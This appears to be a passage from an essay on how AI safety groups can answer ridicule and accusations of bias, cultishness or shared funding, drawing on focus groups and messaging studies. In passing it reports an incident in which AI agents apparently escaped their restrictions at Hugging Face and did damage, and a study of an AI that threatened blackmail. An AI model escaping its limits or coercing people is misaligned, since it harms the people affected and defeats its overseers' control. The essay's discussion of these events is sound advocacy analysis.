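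The second script differed in other ways, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber, so the break-in may not be the only reason it did better. Focus groups are also small, and nobody in these groups heard an opponent mock the script. But admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction evidently didn't ruin the message, and it takes away a joke that an opponent would otherwise make.

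### "A corporate plot"

Suppose a columnist in a business newspaper accuses a small nonprofit of doing Anthropic's work because it wants the government to license the most powerful AI models. The nonprofit can't prove it is sincere and can only point to things it has done that would make no sense if it worked for Anthropic, such as supporting a rule the company opposes. If it has never done anything like that, its reply will be weak, and it may want to consider why it hasn't.

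The reply should be a short letter to the same newspaper, because its readers have already seen the accusation. A law professor with no industry ties would be a better author than the nonprofit's director, and an Anthropic employee would be the worst choice. The letter could give one example of the nonprofit's independence and then return to licensing, since a rule can be good even if it was proposed for a bad reason.

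The focus groups suggest leaving out the famous executives, whose warnings could also feed this charge. A respectful tone also makes sense, because some insiders understand the suspicion. In a survey of AI safety experts described in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a METR researcher compared the field to a world where people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

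The nonprofit should not reply if the accusation appears only in a post that a few hundred people have seen, or if the only person available to write the reply is someone whose salary depends on Anthropic.

### "They all have the same funders"

This charge is largely true. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of the field's treatment of race, cites earlier research that found "overlapping funding networks" among people who work on catastrophic risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* names two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, as early investors in Anthropic.

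A podcast host might correctly tell listeners that an AI testing organization's main donor holds Anthropic stock and that several of the organization's researchers used to work at Anthropic. The organization could answer that it is "fully independent", or it could publish the details of these ties.

Here the host already has the evidence, and reporters can check it, so denying the charge would be unwise. With a 90% chance of exposure, the group's average in the invented ratings used earlier is 2.3 if it denies the charge and 3.9 if it explains.

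Disclosure also has a drawback, as Susmann and Wegener found with their stock-owning investigator. An organization that publishes its donors' holdings will presumably lose some trust among readers who would otherwise never have found out about them. No study seems to have compared disclosure with denial for an advocacy group's funding, so the size of that loss is unknown. But officials and journalists, the readers who matter most to an evaluator, are likely to look for this information themselves.

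The chief executive should sign the disclosure, because outsiders can't vouch for the accounts unless they have audited them. It might read:

> Last year [number]% of our income came from a foundation that owned Anthropic stock, and [number] of our researchers used to work at AI companies. Researchers may not test a former employer's models for two years. No donor sees our findings before we publish them. The list below includes every grant we have received.

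The two rules in the middle matter more than the numbers. An organization without such rules should adopt them before it writes the page. Reform worked best in the experiments on companies, and this reform wouldn't require the organization to give up its cause. It should publish the page on its website before anyone attacks it. After that, it can send the link to reporters who ask and ignore most repetitions of the charge, but it should respond to new facts, such as a researcher's undisclosed job offer.

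### "A cult"

For years, critics have compared worry about AI to a religion. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article whose sources said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of arguments about AI risk, includes another comparison with religion and an argument that blames the fear on men's anxiety about their status. These arguments try to explain why people believe in the danger without addressing whether it is real.

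That would be a fair answer to an essay, but it would be a weak reply to a comedian who calls an organization "a doomsday cult with spreadsheets". "We are not a cult" would be worse, for the same reason that "I'm not a witch" was a bad answer. The insult also contains some truth. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography of the field that found close-knit networks with their own jargon.

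An organization that is ridiculed should usually say nothing about the joke and try to give bystanders a different picture of its members. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told an audience of video creators that people outside the field don't talk about "recursive self-improvement" or "mesa-optimizers". He had learned to explain his work by talking to strangers in bars and airports. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants "regular people" to raise the subject in their own communities. A nurse who speaks at her town's library is harder to picture as a cultist than an organization's press officer is. Both approaches fit Jazaieri and Rucker's finding that satire did no more harm than criticism once people had imagined a pleasant meeting with the target.

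An organization should not stay silent when ridicule comes with an allegation about its conduct, for example that it pressures employees to cut off their families. It should answer quickly and with evidence, though even an accurate denial may meet the same distrust as the denial by the feminist protesters in Naunov's study.

### Saying plainly that everyone might die

AI safety groups disagree about what they should say in the first place. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people to say what they really believe. He argues that listeners are more likely to dismiss a belief if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and that hedging makes them suspicious.

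Soares's example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had wanted it to be explicit about extinction. A friend who helped draft the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had taken it for ordinary industry regulation, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he wrote. He admits that the bill's failure fits both views.

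If Soares is right, plain speech should attract less ridicule and fewer accusations of hidden motives than timid speech. He blames hedging for a common caricature that effective altruists want people to worry about AI because of a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. One objection from commenters on his essay was that if a speaker treats an unusual belief as obvious, listeners may wonder whether he thinks they are idiots.

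Soares's main evidence is the praise his book received before publication. Five of the seven national security professionals he approached praised it strongly. But nobody tested a more cautious version for comparison, and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public, possibly because they feared ridicule.

Mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* reports a pilot survey of about 1,400 Americans, who liked work on pandemics about equally whether or not the description mentioned "the destruction of humanity". However, they generally liked the more controversial descriptions of causes less. The word "longtermism" did badly in related surveys, but a spokesperson can be candid about extinction without using it.

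### Leading with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for starting with everyday concerns. A robot takeover is a poor starting point because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives.

The researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which they found most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This is good evidence of which messages people prefer but weaker evidence of which ones persuade them, because the researchers didn't measure views before and after, and people may remember a message about extinction longest even if they rank it last.

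On this view, groups that talk about jobs and children should face less ridicule, since few comedians want to mock a mother who worries about her son's chatbot. But they may face other attacks. When Blue Rose Research tested messages about job loss, ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) called the result "a Democratic Party messaging document". Soares's argument also suggests that if a group privately expects extinction but talks only about jobs, opponents can present its real beliefs as a secret they have uncovered.

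The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping the issue of extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organizes will shape the law. Their disagreement is about the success of the cause and has little to do with ridicule.

Polls suggest that people don't need to believe in extinction to support regulation. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that likely voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The focus groups also supported specific rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Voters who believe in the risk don't necessarily make AI a top priority, either. Jain (2026) found in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters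 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Advocates can make a distant danger feel personal without changing the subject to jobs. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In two experiments, writing the story made the problem feel closer than an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites from hackers, but by only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment was about the dangers of AI, and critics could easily mock a safety group for using an AI system to frighten people about AI.

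The script that worked in the focus groups combined the two approaches. It began with jobs, children and privacy, then described the Hugging Face break-in, and finally raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. This seems safest for a general audience because it starts with familiar problems and still states the frightening conclusion.

### Paying video creators

Some groups have concluded that the problem is who delivers their message, so they pay other people to deliver it. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular series *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

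Viewers already know and like these creators, so they may be less likely to see AI safety as the obsession of a strange group in Berkeley. The creators can also disagree with their sponsors. Hank Green, the best known of them, said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so it would be hard to call him a cultist.

But these payments to creators are what critics mean by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A creator who hides a sponsorship would give them a real scandal, and even one who discloses it loses some of an outsider's credibility. The pressure to attract viewers can also make the caricature more accurate. One of ControlAI's collaborations is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The creator Drew Spartz's video about an AI that threatened blackmail reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on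 a detail deep in the research paper.

View counts don't show whether viewers believed the warning, thought better of the sponsor or wrote to their representatives, but a randomized trial could.

### Where AI safety is a special case

The corrections that worked in experiments usually rested on a fact that settled the question, such as the ingredients of Marmite. No past event can show that AI will cause human extinction. One expert in Field's survey complained of a warning, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can escape their restrictions and do damage, and it persuaded the focus groups. But a critic can accept every detail and still think extinction absurd. A group that presents such an incident as proof that AI will cause extinction will also look foolish if the next few incidents are harmless.

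Research on companies assumes that one organization decides what to say. AI safety has no single spokesperson, so a careful group can end up answering for a careless one. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The man arrested had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, and it was right to respond quickly, because bystanders will take an alleged link to violence seriously as a factual accusation. Most jokes don't need an answer from every group in the field, and a small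 joke could look important if several groups answered it at once.

The mockers in the experiments also had no power over their targets. A government can investigate a nonprofit or cancel its contracts, so some groups will have reason to keep quiet even when a reply would persuade people. The usual argument for silence, that replying spreads the insult, is weak here because a president's insults already reach nearly everyone. The risk is that replying to the president makes AI safety a partisan issue. Conservatives in the focus groups mistrusted "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular rules, such as a requirement that companies be able to shut down their AI in a crisis. A group that wants their support could answer the charge of "hoax" by describing the break-in and the rule that might have stopped it, without naming the president.
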